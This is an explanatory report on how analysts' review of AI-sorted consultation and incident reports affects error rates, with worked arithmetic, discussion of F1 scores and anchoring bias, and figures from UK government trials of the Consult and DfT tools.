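# Human review of AI-generated analytic reports in government: what analysts' corrections do to error rates

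## How AI-assisted reports are made, and where analysts review them

Public bodies receive large amounts of text, such as consultation responses, incident reports, inspection notes, complaints and news. Officials or contractors have traditionally read this material by hand, sorted it by subject, counted how often each subject came up and written a report for decision-makers. In the past few years, several governments have given part of that work to language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to produce new text in response to written instructions, or prompts.

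The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing them takes some 75,000 working days, or about 150 days each, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that a single consultation at the UK's Department for Transport can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses, which teams of officials used to spend several months classifying.

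Governments that use models for this work usually promise human-in-the-loop review, in which a person examines a model's output and can change it before anyone uses it. That person, the analyst, may be a policy official, an inspector or an intelligence officer. The effect of the review depends a good deal on where in the process it takes place, because an analyst can easily correct some errors at one stage but cannot correct them at the next.

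### What counts as government monitoring

In government monitoring, as the term is used here, public bodies routinely read large streams of text to learn what is happening or what people think. This includes consultations, incident reports, inspection records, hotlines, and the news and intelligence that security agencies follow. Officials also use "monitoring" for the separate activity of tracking how well an AI tool performs.

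Consultations differ from incident reports and complaints in ways that matter for review. A consultation puts set questions to the public and closes on a fixed date, and its readers mostly want to know which views were common. Incident reports and complaints keep arriving and don't answer set questions, and one rare report may matter more than a hundred ordinary ones. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an independent office that audits and inspects the department's hospitals and benefits, runs a hotline for complaints. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records 21,365 contacts between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 117 a day. Hotline staff triage these contacts and search them for emerging trends. A sorting tool that correctly ranks the ten most common complaints could still serve the hotline poorly if it obscured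 the first three reports of a new danger. Most of the published government evidence on AI and review comes from consultations, so applying it to hotlines and incident reports requires care.

### One batch of reports from start to finish

Suppose a ferry safety office receives 4,000 incident reports from crews in one quarter. Each report is an item, one unit of text to sort. The office uses a language model to find out what is going wrong and how often.

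Its procedure resembles that of Consult, the UK government's tool for sorting consultation responses. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the tool. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, lists the model's tasks. The model was then OpenAI's GPT-4o, but i.AI said it was changing the tool constantly, so the details may be out of date.

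Four thousand reports are too many for one prompt, so software divides them into, say, 40 batches of 100. The model lists the recurring subjects in each batch. (Consult first labels every response as for or against the proposal and forms its batches from those labels, a step that doesn't apply to incident reports.) Another prompt merges the 40 lists, so that "slippery gangway", "fall while boarding" and "ramp accident" become a single theme. A further prompt tidies the wording, leaving the ferry office with 25 themes.

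An analyst can first step in at this point, to approve the theme list. Suppose 60 of the 4,000 reports concern overheated e-bike batteries on the car deck. That averages one or two reports in each of the 40 batches, few enough that the model may leave them out of its lists or fold them into "engine-room fires" when it merges the lists. An analyst who knows ferries can add the missing theme. Correcting individual reports later can't restore it, because those corrections use the same 25 themes. Anyone reviewing a battery report then has to choose the nearest wrong theme or none. The reviewer may well notice the gap, but fixing it still requires changing the list and running the sorting again.

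Approving a list of themes is difficult because the screen shows only the themes the model found. To identify any it missed, the analyst needs either expert knowledge or a sample of raw reports to compare with the list. The Scottish Government, the first to use Consult on a live consultation, rightly had experts check and refine the themes before the tool sorted any responses into them (Think Digital Partners, *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations*, 2025).

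Once the list of themes is agreed, the next step is theme mapping, which assigns each item to one or more themes. The model receives each report with the 25 themes and returns those that apply. In Consult, it can return several themes or none, and it gives a reason for its choice. For example, if a deckhand slipped on the gangway at 05:40, near the end of a double shift, the model might map the report to "gangway falls" but miss "crew fatigue".

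An analyst who reads that report can add the second theme. Correcting single items is the only kind of review that fixes the office's record of a particular report, and sometimes that record matters. If a crew writes that a lifeboat would not launch, the office has to send an engineer, however accurate its total for lifeboat faults may be. Analysts can also change a right answer into a wrong one at this stage, which is called a false correction.

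Scottish Government staff manually reviewed all 2,000 responses to a consultation because it was Consult's first live test, PublicTechnology reported. Reviewing every response is thorough, but it is less practical in larger exercises. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* describes an exercise in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours verifying the results. If those 22 hours are the experts' combined working time, they had about a second and a half per response. That is too little time to read them all, so they must have checked a selection, the themes and totals, or some mixture of these.

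At the ferry office, ordinary software adds up the mappings reliably, but it carries every mapping error into the totals. Analysts can estimate these errors with a random audit, in which they check items drawn by chance so that the result can be generalised to the whole body of text. An analyst who labels 400 randomly drawn reports can estimate how often the model overlooks fatigue in the 3,600 she has not read. She could not get that estimate by correcting items that looked odd, because those items are not typical, and a report with one plausible theme and one missing theme does not look odd. Unless analysts read every report, no other point of review will show how far the model's totals are biased in one direction.

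In some systems, the model finally drafts a narrative from the totals and a selection of reports. Consult instead displays its themes on a dashboard, and civil servants write the consultation report themselves. When a model writes the draft, it can introduce errors that no earlier check could have found, because the sentences did not yet exist. Suppose the ferry office's draft says, "Gangway falls rose this winter, mainly because of ice." The total for gangway falls may be correct. But if only 20 of the reports mention ice, and the model had no figures for the previous winter, the model has invented both the rise and its cause. An analyst can catch these errors only by checking each claim against the totals and the original reports. Checking whether the draft covers what is in the reports also shows what the model has left out.

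Someone senior then signs off the report. The earlier checks used only the 4,000 reports that reached the system. If the busiest harbour's reports never arrived, the theme list, mappings, audit and draft may all be sound and the report still wrong. A person who knows the fleet might notice the gap and ask why that harbour had no accidents. Sign-off is also the only stage at which someone takes responsibility for the whole process, including whether colleagues did the earlier checks and whether the report is reliable enough for the decision that depends on it.

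### What calibration means

People who work on such systems use "calibration" for several different tasks. It can mean correcting outputs, as when the ferry analyst adds a battery theme or marks the deckhand's report as a case of fatigue. Anyone who then opens the corrected item sees the new label.

Correction can also mean adjusting totals. Suppose the model labels 300 reports "crew fatigue", all correctly, but analysts estimate from the random audit that it finds only three of every four reports that mention fatigue. The best estimate of the true number is then 300 divided by 0.75, or 400. The office can publish that figure without knowing which reports the model missed, though those reports, about 100 of them, will still be mislabeled.

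In statistics and forecasting, "calibration" has an older sense, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a model marks 1,000 of its mappings as 90% certain and 900 of them are right, its stated confidence is well calibrated. Researchers also apply the idea to people, so an analyst's trust is well calibrated if she relies on the model where it is usually right and doubts it where it is often wrong. Calibration in this sense doesn't change any output. A model that reports 60% confidence on every item and is right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it is still wrong on 40% of the items.

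Here "calibration by analysts" means that analysts use their own judgement to correct themes or single items in the output, or to adjust the totals. When discussing how well confidence or trust matches accuracy, this report uses the words "confidence" or "trust" instead of "calibration".

### Who works this way now

Consult is the best-documented case. According to UK government figures, it supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments during its pilot. Ministers plan to offer it to all central departments from 2027, "subject to further rollout and testing". The UK government's *Consult* (2026), a notice dated 22 July 2026, invites teams to join a waitlist because the tool is already at capacity.

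In principle, Consult allows review at nearly every stage. Users can edit any model output, and DSIT expects civil servants to quality-assure the material before it goes into a consultation report. The department does not specify how much checking that requires, and it acknowledged unresolved legal questions about how to ensure that every response still receives proper consideration. After the Scottish test, in which staff read everything, Computer Weekly reported a government plan to use the tool on major consultations without full manual review. If that report is right, the test measured a more laborious kind of review than most later users will do.

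The UK Department for Transport also developed its own Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The tool generates themes and maps responses to them in separate steps, and reviewers in a live pilot could see and amend its first analysis. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from MHCLG Digital at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, describes a pilot that applies AI to residents' and developers' comments on local plans to reduce the time planning officers spend grouping and summarising them.

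The VA's inspector general uses a model in inspections, which are closer to monitoring in the everyday sense. The office already had AI tools that transcribe and summarise recorded interviews, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025). By August 2026, inspectors had also run standardised prompts, which colleagues had reviewed, in Microsoft's Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations for a report on the Northern Arizona VA Health Care System (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026). The team then compared the output with the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it. In the ferry example's terms, this is claim checking followed by sign-off. The office doesn't give a count of the errors its inspectors found, so an outsider cannot tell how many the comparison caught, if any.

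The same office has faulted others for failing to collect such information. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that, in an investigation of AI chat tools in the VA's clinical work, the office criticised the lack of a feedback loop and of any way to detect patterns in errors. Clinicians who correct notes one at a time may fix each mistake they see without learning that the tool repeats it.

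A report from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is at the far end of the range. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The headline of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, though the article also says more cautiously that the report "may be" the first of its kind. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing the news outlet Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". Government Executive's more detailed account, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), contains no statement by Ellis that people played no part. It reports his promise that future AI "coworkers" will not do the analysts' thinking for them, but will draft key judgments and compare drafts with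 the agency's standards for analytic work. That comparison is a form of review, so a model would also do some of the checking.

The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke at length about AI on 30 June without mentioning the report, in remarks published as the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). The claim that the report was made without human involvement therefore rests on brief second-hand accounts. Unlike the ferry example, the claim also does not distinguish between who wrote the report and whether an analyst reviewed it. An analyst can still check a report written entirely by a model before anyone acts on it, and none of these accounts establishes whether one did so here.

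## How errors are counted, and the arithmetic of review

An analyst who reviews a model's output nearly always changes something. The number of changes is a poor guide to whether the review helped, because some changes remove errors and others add them. To learn whether it helped, an office has to count the errors before and after the review. That requires a definition of an error and something to compare the output with.

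### Precision, recall and the F1 score

When a model maps items to themes, a false positive is a theme it assigned but shouldn't have, and a false negative is a theme it should have assigned but didn't. Precision is the share of assigned themes that are right, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of the right themes that the model assigned, so false negatives lower it.

The F1 score combines the two in a single number between 0 and 1:

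F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't score high by doing well on only one of them. If each report had only one right theme and the ferry office's model assigned all 25 themes to every report, its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 0.04 and its F1 score about 0.08.

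*Consult Evaluation* (2025), the Incubator for AI's test of the UK government's tool on a consultation about disability benefits, gives a simple example in its annex. An analyst assigns themes A and C to a response, and the model assigns only A. The model's precision is 1 because its one theme is right, and its recall is 0.5 because it found one of the two right themes. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or two thirds. The deckhand's report, with its missing fatigue theme, would get the same score.

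This version of the score is "multi-label", meaning an item can have several themes at once. The Incubator for AI calculates it for each response and then averages over the responses, so a response with six themes counts no more than one with a single theme. It leaves out responses that neither the analyst nor the model gave a theme, because the formula is undefined for them and counting them as successes would raise the average.

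An average like this can hide the complete loss of a rare theme. Suppose the ferry office's model handles every report perfectly except the 60 about overheated e-bike batteries. Each of those has one other theme, and the model finds that one but always misses the battery theme. Those 60 reports each score two thirds and the other 3,940 score 1, so the average is 0.995 even though the office has no record of the battery problem. F1 also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, whereas hotline staff would much rather read a few irrelevant complaints than miss a dangerous one. An office that monitors hazards should therefore look at recall for each theme separately.

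### When the reference label is in doubt

All of these measures need a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. Statistical agencies have struggled to produce such labels for decades, because they used to employ hundreds of clerks to turn written answers into numerical codes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, explained that the agency often had to define the "true" code as the one chosen by a majority of three or more experts. The experts disagreed with each other, and when five expert coders repeated their work in a study of the 1970 census, their second answers often differed from their first. Lyberg found this disturbing because the agency was using the same experts to supply the true codes.

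The US National Center for Health Statistics used a similar majority rule for the causes listed on death certificates. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes how two further coders independently coded a 10% sample of each coder's work. When at least two of the three coders entered the same code, it became the preferred code, and any coder who had entered a different one was normally charged with an error. The rule is practical, but it can charge a correct coder with an error when the other two make the same mistake.

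People can disagree about a label without either being mistaken. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term *human label variation* for disagreement that arises because a question is subjective or has more than one plausible answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what each person believes the right label to be from how consistently that person applies the belief. Suppose a crew member writes, "I'd been on since four." One safety officer labels the report "crew fatigue", and another says it mentions only a long shift. Both readings are defensible, and more careful labelling won't settle the matter, though a clearer definition of the theme might. If one officer labels the same report differently on Monday and Friday, that is ordinary measurement error. A single reference label makes more sense for a report that a lifeboat would not launch than for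 a remark about tiredness.

Reference labels can also be incomplete. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled more than 10,000 sentences for what each revealed about the speaker, such as sex or diet. An expert later reviewed a set of sentences whose labels were disputed. Against the expert's answers, the original labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only about 0.5. Recall over the whole collection was probably higher, since these were disputed cases. Still, people doing routine labelling seem to miss correct labels more often than they add wrong ones.

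Themes missing from the reference labels lower a good model's score. If the labels contained no false themes but only half of the right ones, a perfect model would have a recall of 1 but an apparent precision of 0.5, because half of its right answers would count as false positives. Its F1 score would be two thirds, the same as that of the model that missed half of the analyst's themes, so nobody could tell from the score alone which model was better.

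### Items, totals and rankings

An office that has settled on its reference labels still has to decide which errors matter to it. Lyberg distinguished gross errors, which are wrong codes on individual records, from net errors, which remain in the published table after mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 400 ferry reports mention crew fatigue, and the model misses 100 of them and wrongly assigns the theme to 100 others. The table would still show the correct total of 400, even though 200 records are wrong.

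Errors cancel like this only if they fall about equally in both directions. If most of the model's errors are missed cases of fatigue, sorting more reports won't correct the undercount.

Errors that cancel out in totals can still distort comparisons over time. A 1965 Swedish labour-force study, cited by Lyberg, examined people whose broad occupational group appeared to have changed between surveys. Only 40% of the changes were real, and the rest were coding errors. Anyone whose code was wrong in one survey and right in the other seemed to have changed occupation. A safety office that follows individual ships from one inspection to the next would face the same problem, even if its quarterly totals were accurate.

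Counting errors affect the ranking of themes less than the counts themselves. The Incubator for AI argues that policy officials mostly need to know which themes were most common, so counting the top theme 280 times instead of 300 does little harm if it still ranks first. When it compared rankings, it left out themes that applied to fewer than 5% of responses, because a small change in the count can move a rare theme several places. That is sensible for a consultation, but at the ferry office the same rule would drop the 60 battery reports, which are 1.5% of the total.

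### The error rate after review

The simplest way to count errors is to call an item wrong if its set of themes isn't exactly right. The model's error rate, *e*, is the share of items it gets wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that analysts notice and change. The rate of false corrections, *f*, is the share of right answers that analysts turn into wrong ones.

After the review, an item can be wrong because the model got it wrong and the analyst didn't notice. That accounts for *e*(1 − *d*) of all items. It can also be wrong because the model got it right and the analyst spoiled it, which accounts for (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review, *e′*, is the sum:

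*e′* = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The formula assumes that analysts correctly fix every error they detect. They won't always, for instance when the right theme is missing from the list. If they correctly fix only a share *r* of the errors they detect, *d* in the formula becomes *d* × *r*.

Two cases, each with 4,000 ferry reports, show how much the effect of review depends on the quality of the model. In the first, the model is wrong on 20% of reports and analysts detect 60% of its errors. In the second, the model is wrong on 3% and analysts detect 30%. In both cases, analysts change 2% of the model's right answers to wrong ones.

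| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 800 (20%) | 120 (3%) |
| Errors fixed | 480 | 36 |
| Errors missed | 320 | 84 |
| False corrections | 64 | about 78 |
| Wrong after review | 384 (9.6%) | about 162 (4.0%) |

Review cuts the weaker model's errors by more than half but increases the stronger model's errors by about a third. Although analysts are no more likely to spoil a right answer from the stronger model, they have far fewer errors to find, find a smaller share of them, and have more right answers to damage. The result for the weaker model also depends on analysts correctly fixing the errors they find. If they did so for only four in five, its error rate after review would be 12%.

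Review helps when it removes more errors than it adds, that is, when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one. The weaker model gives four, and its analysts are 30 times as likely to catch an error as to spoil a right answer, so they remove far more errors than they add. The stronger model gives about 32, but its analysts are only 15 times as likely to catch an error as to spoil a right answer, so they add more errors than they remove. To break even, they would have to catch about 65% of the errors or spoil fewer than 1% of the right answers.

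By the same condition, an analyst stops being useful when the model's error rate falls to *f* / (*d* + *f*). For an analyst who detects 30% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers, that rate is 6.25%. Her review lowers the error rate if the model is wrong more often than that, and raises it if the model is wrong less often. If the rates stay the same, each further review by a similar analyst moves the error rate closer to 6.25%, so a second review would raise it again for a model that started below that level.

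Researchers have worked out the same arithmetic for language models that revise answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split accuracy after revision into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that, for a model that is usually right, a low rate of harmful changes can cancel the gains from a much higher rate of recovery. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave a limit for the rate of harmful changes. When 95% of the initial answers are right, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 of those right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

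Reitich also measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems. The model Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of them alone. When it first saw a worked solution from a weaker model, Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. Its accuracy fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. These rates don't apply to human analysts, but the formula does, because it only adds up gains and losses.

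For people, *d* varies widely with the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions.

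A better model may therefore make errors that are harder for reviewers to catch. If half of a model's errors were misspellings and half were violations of the definitions, the experiment's online workers would catch about 56% of them. If a new version no longer made the misspellings, they would catch 31% of the remaining errors. Both *e* and *d* would fall, as they do between the two ferry cases. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and analysts who know their field may be better than online workers at finding violations of the definitions.

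### What happens when analysts see the model's answer first

An office needs to know *e* to use the formula, and the obvious way to estimate it is to see how often analysts change the model's answers. The Incubator for AI did something close to this. Its reviewers saw each response with the themes Consult had chosen for it and used tickboxes to edit those themes. The edited version then served as the reference label. This is a non-blind evaluation, whereas in a blind one people label the items without seeing the model's answer.

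A non-blind evaluation usually overstates the model's accuracy, because every error that an analyst overlooks becomes part of the reference label and counts as a success. For the weaker model, analysts change the 12% of items in which they detect an error and the 1.6% in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. They leave the other 86.4% unchanged, so the model appears to be 86.4% accurate when its true accuracy is 80%. If an analyst approved everything without reading it, the model would score 100%.

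False corrections lower the model's apparent accuracy, because they count its correct answers as errors. For the stronger model, they almost cancel out the overlooked errors, so its apparent accuracy of 97.2% is very close to the true 97%. This close match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. It also hides a worse problem, which is that the edited labels, which the office would treat as the truth, are only 96% accurate.

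Researchers in other fields noticed this problem long ago. In medicine, a doctor who already knows the result of a new test may interpret the reference test differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this effect *diagnostic review bias*, and uses *incorporation bias* for the overestimate of accuracy that results when the new test is part of the reference. US health statisticians introduced independent coding of death certificates for 1970 data for much the same reason. According to Harris and French, a checker who sees the first coder's work tends to favour it.

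Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured the size of the effect among people with months of training. Five student annotators produced three reference versions of the grammatical labels for 360 sentences, one by correcting a person's work and the other two by correcting the output of two different programs. The programs did about equally well against the version that began with a person's work. Each program appeared to make about a third to a half fewer errors when measured against labels edited from its own output, and on those labels it appeared to beat the other program. Judges who didn't know where the labels came from preferred the version that began with a person's work in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the program and the type of label, so the lower error counts didn't simply reflect better labels.

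The gap can be larger when the task involves more interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had online workers assign themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York, a task fairly close to sorting consultation responses. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The same GPT-4 output had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, so the rise of 0.32 came entirely from the change in reference labels. The lower figure may somewhat understate the model's accuracy, because its output could have included valid themes that people working alone had missed.

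GPT-4's suggestions also changed the substance of the findings. Among people's own reasons for their vaccination decisions, "basing decisions on data" was the least common in the unassisted labels, with 4 excerpts. In the labels made with the suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second. An office that checked its totals against the assisted labels would not have found this change, because those labels had shifted with the model's suggestions.

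When no answer is certain to be correct, some evaluators measure how often people agree with each other. They reason that a model is about as good as a person if it matches an analyst as often as two analysts match each other. The Incubator for AI uses this comparison as its baseline, acknowledging that its reviewers' labels are not guaranteed to be correct. But both of its analysts had also started from the model's answers, which weakens the comparison.

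Suppose two analysts each review the model's answers for all 4,000 ferry reports, and each independently changes 25% of them. Each analyst's final answers then match the model's on 75% of the reports. The two analysts' answers match each other wherever neither made a change, which is 75% of 75%, or about 56% of the reports. They also match where both made the same change, but both changed only about 6% of the reports, so the analysts agree on at most 62.5%. Each analyst therefore agrees with the model more often than with the other analyst.

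This result would be the same if the model had been right about every report and the analysts had only introduced errors. One set of edits separates each analyst from the model, while two sets separate the analysts from each other. The comparison is still somewhat informative because real analysts' edits are not independent. If the model makes obvious errors, both analysts will tend to change the same reports in the same way, and they may then agree with each other more than with the model. The Incubator for AI found this, by a small margin, when pairs of reviewers checked responses from an organised campaign. Such a result is therefore a warning about the model, while the opposite result is weak evidence in its favour.

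Agreement between the analysts is also an unreliable measure of human consistency, because they have seen the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn that it may overstate the quality of the labels. In the New York experiment, only 8% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested were chosen by all five people when they worked alone. That share was 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on their screens.

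Blind labels avoid both distortions, and they needn't come from separate staff. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's, so the project had an independent answer and could also catch what people had overlooked. To measure a review, an office needs the model's output, the reviewed output and a blind reference label for the same randomly drawn items. It can then count the errors that analysts fixed and the right answers they changed to wrong ones.

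Overall accuracy before and after review doesn't show how many errors the review fixed and how many it introduced. Reitich illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. With those totals, it could have fixed none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

Even with all three versions, *d* is hard to measure when the model is accurate. If the ferry office labels 400 reports blind and the model is wrong on 3% of them, the sample contains about 12 errors. Catching one more or one fewer would change the estimated detection rate by about eight percentage points. Mistakes in the reference labels also distort the measurements. If the labels are wrong on 5% of the reports, they contain more errors than the model's output does, and some corrections counted as false will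 be right.

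## Government trials of tools that sort consultation responses

The most detailed published trials of AI-assisted sorting come from UK government teams, and all concern public consultations or calls for evidence. Most were non-blind, but the Department for Transport also ran a blind test of its tool, which scored much lower in that test than in live use.

### Three trials of Consult

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which asked six open questions. The UK government announced that Scottish experts had "manually reviewed every response too". According to the Incubator for AI, six experts divided the responses among themselves and edited the themes Consult had chosen, rather than sorting the responses from scratch. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the responses, and Consult's F1 score against their edited labels was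 0.76.

Only one expert reviewed each response, so nobody could tell how much two experts would have differed. The Incubator for AI instead cited an earlier, unpublished trial in which comparing two reviewers' work gave a score of 0.81.

In a second trial, two groups of reviewers worked on a sample of responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water industry regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult compared with each group, and 0.74 for the two groups compared with each other.

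The largest trial used the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to its 17 questions. In a "double review" phase, two people reviewed each response, covering 1,000 responses per question. In the "single review" phase that followed, one person reviewed each response, covering up to 5,000 per question.

| Consultation | Responses left unchanged | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
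|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 60% | 0.76 | not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DWP | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the two trials that measured both kinds of agreement, people agreed with Consult more than with each other. The Incubator for AI concluded from the DWP figures that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process. But both reviewers in the double-review phase started from Consult's answers and, according to the Incubator for AI, "independently judged the mapping that Consult had provided".

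The Water Commission's figures give an idea of how much this shared starting point matters. The government announced that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts on almost 83% of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55%. Those percentages aren't comparable, because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had one. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's catalogue of its own evaluations, gives fairer figures for Consult. Reviewers left its themes unchanged on 64% to 69% of responses.

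At least one group kept Consult's answer on 83% of responses. If one group kept it on 64% and the other on 69%, and all these figures describe the same responses, then both groups kept it on about 50% (64 + 69 − 83). The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so on these assumptions nearly all of their agreement came from keeping Consult's answer, and only about five percentage points came from making the same change.

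Both groups changed Consult's answer on the remaining 17% of responses. If they had chosen which responses to change at random, that figure would have been about 11%, so some of Consult's answers probably looked wrong to both groups. But the groups made the same change to fewer than a third of these responses.

The DWP comparison also has the weakness that its two scores come from different phases. The 0.710 between reviewers comes from the double-review phase, while Consult's 0.816 comes from the single-review phase, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. If that feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers would probably have agreed more in the second phase too. A fair comparison would use first-phase scores for both Consult against each reviewer and the reviewers against each other. The summary table for the main consultation doesn't include this comparison, but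 the annex gives those scores for a smaller set of responses.

### The campaign responses

An outside website ran a campaign about the DWP proposals and collected answers to three open questions. The Incubator for AI put these through the same two phases, with 1,000 responses per question in double review and 500 in single review.

In double review, Consult scored about 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other. The reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In single review, Consult's score was about 0.86 (confidence interval 0.84 to 0.87).

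The Incubator for AI notes that some of the confidence intervals in the double review overlap, and calls the results as a whole "sufficiently encouraging". It concludes that Consult matches and may surpass the usual agreement between people. But it doesn't explain why the score almost doubled, and in its conclusion it compares the later 0.86 with the earlier 0.48. In the like-for-like comparison within the double review, Consult scored slightly below the reviewers.

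Experts may have revised the campaign themes between the phases, as they did for the main consultation, and vague themes could have caused the low scores. Reviewers in the second phase may also have had better instructions or been more willing to accept what was on the screen. Better themes would have made the output more useful, whereas more accepting reviewers would have changed only the labels used to judge it. Having reviewers label a few hundred responses blind, using both versions of the themes, would have helped to distinguish these two effects.

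The low scores show that reviewers rewrote a large share of Consult's answers even with those answers in front of them, so they weren't simply approving them. But the score moved from below 0.5 to 0.86 for the same tool and the same three questions, so it depends heavily on the themes and the reviewers. It would be unwise to treat 0.816 as a fixed property of Consult.

### How quickly reviewers worked, and what they changed

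DWP reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response, and Scottish reviewers took 23. The Incubator for AI argues that reviewers took the time they needed, because they spent longer on long responses and changed more themes in them. The pattern is clear in Scotland, where responses reviewed in less than five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and 1.1 changes. It is weaker in the DWP trial, where average changes rose only from 0.40 to 0.72.

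The time reviewers spent on each response limited how thoroughly they could check it, but doesn't establish whether they noticed the errors. DWP responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. Someone reading at 240 words a minute would need about eight seconds for the text, leaving two to 12 seconds for the themes. That may be enough to see whether the ticked themes fit, but searching the rest of the list for a missing one takes longer.

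Reviewers evidently did search the list, because they added far more themes than they removed. In the DWP trial's single-review phase they added 19,047 and removed 6,498. The Scottish reviewers added 1,671 and removed 763. The Incubator for AI infers that people lean towards including a theme where Consult would leave it out. Consult may equally have missed themes that were plainly there. The edits don't show which explanation is right, and the evaluation counts every addition as an omission by Consult.

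The DWP trial also tested for bias against disabled respondents and found none. Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on responses from people who reported neither. The similar scores are reassuring about the errors that reviewers caught, but they would not reflect any misreadings of disabled respondents that reviewers also missed.

### Reviewing the list of themes

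Four Scottish policy professionals reviewed the theme list before Consult sorted any responses. They read the proposed themes, a longer list from before Consult's last round of merging, and a few example responses for each theme. Over several rounds, they asked for changes, such as splitting a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, and an engineer updated the list. The reviewers found the process exhausting, partly because they feared that any mistake would be permanent once they signed off the list.

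The list still had gaps. When the experts reviewed the sorted responses, they added the label "Other" to 14% of them, usually because no listed theme fitted. Consult could also apply that label but did so only 47 times, compared with the reviewers' 793, and often applied "No Reason Given" instead. Consult was therefore poor at identifying responses that fell outside its list, which makes reviewing the list more important.

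The reviewers chose "Other" for three reasons. Some responses contained an important new theme, some were negative in a way that no category covered, and for others the reviewers said they had chosen it by mistake, forgetting that a suitable theme was already on the list.

When the analysts went back to the responses marked "Other", they often found that a theme on the original long list would have covered them. They concluded that they should have trusted the tool's themes more and changed them less, and they advised other departments to do the same. Analysts rarely say that their own corrections may have done harm. However, the user research involved only four or five people, and the analysts weren't entirely at fault. Consult had already shortened the long list before they began and may have removed some of the useful themes.

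In the DWP trial, reviewers could choose "None of the above" when a response fit no theme on the list. They did so for 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in single review, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI takes this as evidence that the list missed no common theme. That seems right, but 3,200 responses could still contain many uncommon themes that the list missed.

The Department for Transport measured omissions from the theme list more directly for its Consultation Analysis Tool, which it has used on about 200,000 responses. The tested version used Google's Gemini models. The tool goes through the same responses several times, shuffling them each time, and merges the resulting lists of themes. It also looks for rare themes that matter to policy, which the department calls "golden insights".

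The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a blind test in which people wrote their own themes for 11 questions. The tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. On the question where it did worst, it found 57%. Only half of the tool's themes matched one written by a person, and the department couldn't tell how many of the others were real themes that people had missed, minor points or made up by the tool. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the matching, and its F1 score on labelled examples was about 0.8.

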